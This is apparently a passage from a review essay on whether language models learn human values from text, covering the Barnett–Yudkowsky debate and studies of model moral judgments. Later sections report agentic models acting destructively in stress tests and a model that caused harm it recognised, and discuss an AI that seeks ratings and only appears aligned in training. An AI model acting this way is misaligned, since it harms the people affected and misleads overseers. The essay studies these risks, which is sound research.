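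The usual reply is that most later values developed from older ideas. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used the principles of the Declaration of Independence to condemn the country that had adopted it. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued for a right to privacy in response to gossip columns and portable cameras, and people now apply much the same reasoning to personal data. Old books contain the complaints of people whom the old values hurt, as well as principles that applied more widely than their authors noticed. Extending a principle to people it had left out may take little invention. Talkie has done something comparable in programming, a very different field. It had never been trained on computer code, but after being given a few examples, it wrote a program to undo a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

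This reply seems right about many values, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model can learn a criticism only if it survives in the training data. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote a long defense of decriminalizing sex between men, but didn't dare publish it, and it did not appear in full until 1978. A model trained on what was in print by 1930 would have missed it.

The other weakness is hindsight. We can pick out Douglass and Warren because we know what came later. The same libraries hold many arguments for sterilizing people whom doctors judged unfit, and many educated readers in 1930 considered this moral progress. Even if a model can repeat the arguments of every reformer of its day, that doesn't show it can tell which ones later generations would agree with.

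### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could use a model with an early cutoff to test both sides. They would list moral positions before looking at any of the model's answers, and sort the positions by what later happened to them.

| Position | Example | Advocates in print before 1931 | Later opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | Ending racial segregation | Yes | Mostly accepted |
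| Abandoned | Sterilizing the "unfit" | Yes | Mostly rejected |
| New | Letting people have their personal data deleted | None known | Widely accepted |

Researchers would first measure the probability the model assigns to each position, much as Levine and colleagues measured how surprising news events from after 1930 were to talkie. Then they would prompt the model to argue from principles that people of its time accepted, and to identify which common practices those principles condemn. If this reasoning made the vindicated positions more probable and the abandoned ones less probable, it would strongly support the reply to Vallor. If it raised the probability of both equally, the model would only be repeating the reformers. Reaching the new positions would count most strongly against the mirror argument.

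Training a second model on the same text without the critics of segregation would show whether the first had derived the position itself or learned it from those critics. The researchers would also have to rule out leakage of later ideas into the model. A model with some knowledge of the United Nations may also have picked up the ideas behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one that learned to converse from Claude may have learned some of Claude's opinions.

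Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can foresee events and inventions, and mention the question of whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Yakura and colleagues collected talkie's answers to 12 moral questions but used them to study living people. *ProgressGym* addresses the right question, but its models had already been trained on texts that contained the answers. A positive result would still not convince Schwitzgebel's skeptic, because the experiment treats the views that prevailed as the ones a good model should reach.

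## Whether general language models have learned human values from text

The models behind ordinary chatbots learn from text with no early cutoff. It includes the writings of Frederick Douglass and his opponents, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and many arguments between strangers about weddings and roommates. Hardly anyone wrote this text to teach a machine what people value, but if any existing record contains that information, this one should. In 2023, AI safety researchers began to argue about whether GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, showed that such text was enough to learn human values from.

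### The trouble with wishes

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained one of those risks with a story about a wish. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you have a device that grants wishes exactly as stated. You wish for her to be far from the center of the building, and the device throws her out of it. If you add that she must survive, she may come out horribly burned. Yudkowsky argued that your wish depends on a very long list of judgments that no single value, such as happiness, could replace.

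Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a similar example in a 2017 talk. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for a fictional AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. A dry floor was an omitted payoff, in the terms used for college admissions and bail.

### Barnett's argument

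AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had made part of this worry out of date.

1. MIRI's researchers described two hard problems. One was to specify human values, which means obtaining a function that can tell a computer how good any outcome is. The other was to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly.
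2. They expected specifying values to be hard mainly because values are complex.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean, even when their literal words say something else.
4. Anyone can get these judgments by asking. An AI that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent, but a programmer can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and use its answer as a rating.
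5. GPT-4 is therefore close to providing an adequate function, one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.
6. Specifying values has turned out easier than MIRI suggested, so its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett argued that an ordinary person's judgment is a high enough standard, because the story about the wish concerns the judgments you yourself would make.

He also wrote that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values, but many people misread him anyway. He later added a similar warning at the top of the post, and after a year he partly blamed his own careless wording. He then restated the main idea more simply, saying that many people who worried about AI around 2015 imagined a system that would follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, and that language models mostly don't treat instructions that way.

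### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine.

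Another commenter explained why preferences might be harder to get right than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about people will make wrong predictions, so training or experience will tend to correct those beliefs. An AI that understands people perfectly but wants something else has no such wrong predictions to learn from. Critics answered that developers can penalize whatever they like in training, including cruelty. They can, but an AI that wants to help people and one that wants high ratings may respond the same way in training, just as several different goals fit Maria's mornings.

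Barnett's side argued more convincingly that a programmer no longer has to write the long list. Once a model contains the judgments, the programmer can ask it what is good with a few lines of code. One skeptic pointed out that a programmer could also use a few lines of code to phone a stranger and ask the same question. Others thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger would lack the context and couldn't keep up with the AI, whereas a language model could be part of the AI.

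A further objection was that a good model of the world makes *every* goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that human values take 1,000,000 bits to describe from scratch, and "whatever raters approve of" takes 900,000. For an AI that already knows a lot about people, specifying human values might take only 40 more bits, and specifying raters' approval only 30. If training favors simple goals as a simplicity prior does, with each extra bit halving a goal's probability, the wrong goal is still $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as the right one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how large the real gap is or which goal it favors. But the example shows why making human values easier to describe doesn't by itself make an AI more likely to adopt them.

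### Reported and idealized values

Soares objected that everyday dilemmas don't test the judgments that matter. A model may know to call an ambulance when someone is in labor and the car has a flat tire, but he thought the hard part was identifying ideas that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either.

Barnett asked for an example of something people could do that AI models would still be unable to do in the near future. Soares suggested training a model only on text up to 1990, similar to the existing models whose training text stops at 1913 or 1930, and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted it would come up with anything like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Soares considered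 this only a loose test of the ability he had in mind.

One commenter suggested the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant reported values, which are what people say they care about and would do. MIRI meant idealized values, which people would arrive at after ideal reflection, using arguments and concepts nobody has thought of yet. (The commenter wasn't sure this second definition was coherent.) For example, someone who eats meat might say there is nothing wrong with it. A language model can learn that from text, but no text records what the same person would think after a thousand years of careful argument.

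The distinction resolves much of the dispute about GPT-4. Soares said he didn't disagree that GPT-4 could identify what was worth pursuing nearly as well as ordinary people, to the extent that they could do it at all. Barnett accepted that idealized values would require much more. He thought GPT-4 was progress toward AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients.

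They still disagree about whether reported values are good enough, and the answer probably depends on how much power the system has. In the social media feed example, pursuing entertainment alone helped the user at first and did serious harm only when the system pushed it much further. Barnett's standard seems reasonable for a system whose users can notice and stop a bad result, but it is harder to defend for one that could permanently change the world. The distinction also doesn't address whether an AI would care about human values, since it could know both kinds and act on neither.

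### Matching people's verdicts

Barnett's claim about reported values is easier to test. The best-known early result came from a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and human participants rated 464 moral scenarios and their average ratings correlated at 0.95.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models do well partly because such scenarios resemble their training text. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each. In one, a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which people rated at −2.94, with negative numbers meaning immoral. When he did it "to shave him", the human rating rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also still rated it immoral to shut an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, so these mistakes are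 weak evidence about what stronger models can do, but they show that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's on familiar examples even if the model fails to notice what an act means.

Stronger models have done well on a harder set of questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 items covering everyday wrongs, excuses, fairness, welfare and character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators 88% to 89% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching one person, and the study used only five annotators in all, but the result fits Barnett's phrase "about as good as humans" quite well.

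Models do worse at reproducing how much people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. For the best individual models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The models came close to the human share when nearly everyone agreed. When people split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

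Some of this gap comes from the measure. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The models also read posts that another model had reworded to disguise them, so they may have missed details that swayed the forum's users. Still, a person who asks a chatbot about a hard case may never learn that half of the public would disagree with its answer.

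### The same verdict for different reasons

Unlike a preference, a value includes reasons, and a verdict doesn't show them, so Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons. For everyday wrongs and for excuses, people and models could choose several principles from a list, such as harm, respect or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of principles they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, if one answer lists harm and respect and the other lists harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. For fairness, each answer gave a single reason, and the table shows how often two answers gave the same one.

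| Agreement on reasons | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Fairness | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasize that models give different reasons from people. The table supports this, but people also differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from models. The similarity among the leading models is more striking, at least for everyday wrongs and excuses. Replacing a group of people with a group of these models would leave the majority verdict much the same but lose a good deal of variety in the reasons. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its verdict.

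Russo and colleagues also found that models drew on a narrower range of values than people did. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the value mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of mentions in the models' explanations and 5.5% in people's. When the researchers gave models sets of values that people had often cited on the same topic, the models' verdicts matched people's much better. The models could apparently use a wider range of values, but the researchers had to supply it from human answers.

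*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) gives a clearer example. People and five models read about a doctor who knew of fraudulent billing and either kept quiet or reported it. They then rated the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

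| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models all thought better of a doctor who spoke up. But people also suspected the doctor of more hostility and saw no greater wish to help, while every model judged the doctor to be kinder. A study of only the overall judgment would have missed this difference. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used another set of dilemmas, about reporting wrongdoing by people of varying closeness. It found that models' decisions tracked people's closely, but that the weight models gave to care was, on average, negatively correlated with the weight people gave it.

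### Larger models and the average American

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that these differences grow as models improve. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behavior that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated for an earlier study. The descriptions follow the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

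The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the public. They rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty violations, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, shifting toward the concerns that American liberals emphasize.

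The models may still have learned what Americans think. Kirgis asked them how wrong each act was, and a model might give its own answer while being able to predict the public's. Kirgis also compared their answers with the average from a single survey published in 2015, and many individual Americans are far from that average too. Kirgis could not tell where in training the differences arose, but models from the same developer tended to give similar answers, which would fit an effect of developers' later training. Kirgis suggests one explanation may be that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for.

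Takemoto found the opposite trend with the Moral Machine, where larger models came closer to the survey's averages. Size accounted for about half of the variation among the 75 configurations. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Release date explained no further variation after accounting for size.

Both results could be right. Takemoto's smallest model had 0.27 billion parameters, and a model that small may struggle to follow a crash scenario. Kirgis mostly tested commercial models that could easily understand the questions. Perhaps a model's judgments first move closer to people's as it becomes more competent, then shift again because of developers' choices. Neither study tests this, and the two use different questions and groups of people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds that newer and larger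 models give firmer answers, probably because training on human preferences penalizes noncommittal ones.

### Moral concepts inside the models

A model might give humanlike answers by copying phrases, without any organized idea of care or loyalty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, checked this in 14 models with public internals. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took the average list, $\bar h$, for stories about violations of care and subtracted the average for other stories:

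$$v_{\text{care}} = \bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}$$

The result is a direction inside the model that should correspond to care. The researchers made one for each of five moral foundations and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. The models never saw these labels, but their internal numbers separated the posts in a way that matched the labels. The pattern was already present in models trained only to predict text, and later training changed parts of it.

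The team also added a multiple of a direction $v$ to the model's internal activations $h$ as it answered, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. This shifted the model's moral judgments in predictable ways, so the directions affect what models answer.

This is good evidence that text can teach a system moral concepts that nobody set as a training target. It casts further doubt on the step of Nguyen's argument that requires a column marking success or failure. But the researchers started from a list of concerns psychologists had already named, and the method can't search for a value that nobody has listed. The evidence also doesn't settle whether a model cares about these concerns, because an AI that used its concept of harm only to predict what raters would dislike might respond to the same intervention in the same way.

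### From answers to actions

Developers can learn more about caring from what models do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models and 55 people reported on a questionnaire with the values they expressed when choosing what to do in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. The correlation was only 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, so a gap between reported and expressed values doesn't distinguish models from people. But the models' choices correlated almost perfectly with each other, while the correlations among people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

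Asking a model to think first doesn't reliably help it act on the values it states. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote often departed from their stated values, even after explicit reasoning. The gap widens when models carry out tasks on their own as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models that score well on moral judgment can act destructively in stress tests when their goals conflict or others pressure them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in repeated simulations of a July 2026 security incident, Anthropic's model often did things that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

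One of Barnett's defenders had asked how anyone could know that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. These results show that a model can recognize harm and still cause it, but not what the model wants, if it wants anything. Yudkowsky had insisted on this distinction between recognizing harm and avoiding it, and Barnett had conceded it from the start. Barnett's prediction that AI wouldn't fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron looks right for simple requests and weaker for agents under pressure.

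### What text adds and what it leaves out

Text can include reasons that other records omit. A court file shows that a judge released someone, and a click log shows that someone replied to a post. On the Reddit forum, people say whether an act was wrong and usually explain why. In complaints, people who suffer from a practice sometimes describe the harm, even when the institution responsible keeps no record of it. A novel can follow a woman who gives up her career to look after her parents, and show both her resentment and her pride. People also express their normative assumptions when they call one choice a lapse and another a sacrifice. But a system that reads conflicting accounts still needs some basis for choosing between them.

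The people who write are not a representative sample of humanity. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) reports that over 93% of the training data for GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, was in English. Around 2020, about 98% of people in Northern Europe used the internet, compared with 29% in Africa. People without internet access can still appear in what others write, but usually in the writer's words rather than their own.

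This imbalance can lead a model to change the meaning of texts it is later given. In 2021 the same researchers asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarize laws, speeches and works of philosophy. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because the wording had already been negotiated to be acceptable to many countries. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so the examples show that such changes happened but not how often. Later models have had much more training in following instructions, which may prevent the crudest of these errors. But that training depends on ratings and principles that developers select, so it can again favor some values over others.

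Even the forum's unusually rich record has a gap, because each dilemma comes from the person who wants a verdict. The other person in the quarrel, such as a brother or roommate, may never know that thousands of strangers have judged it.
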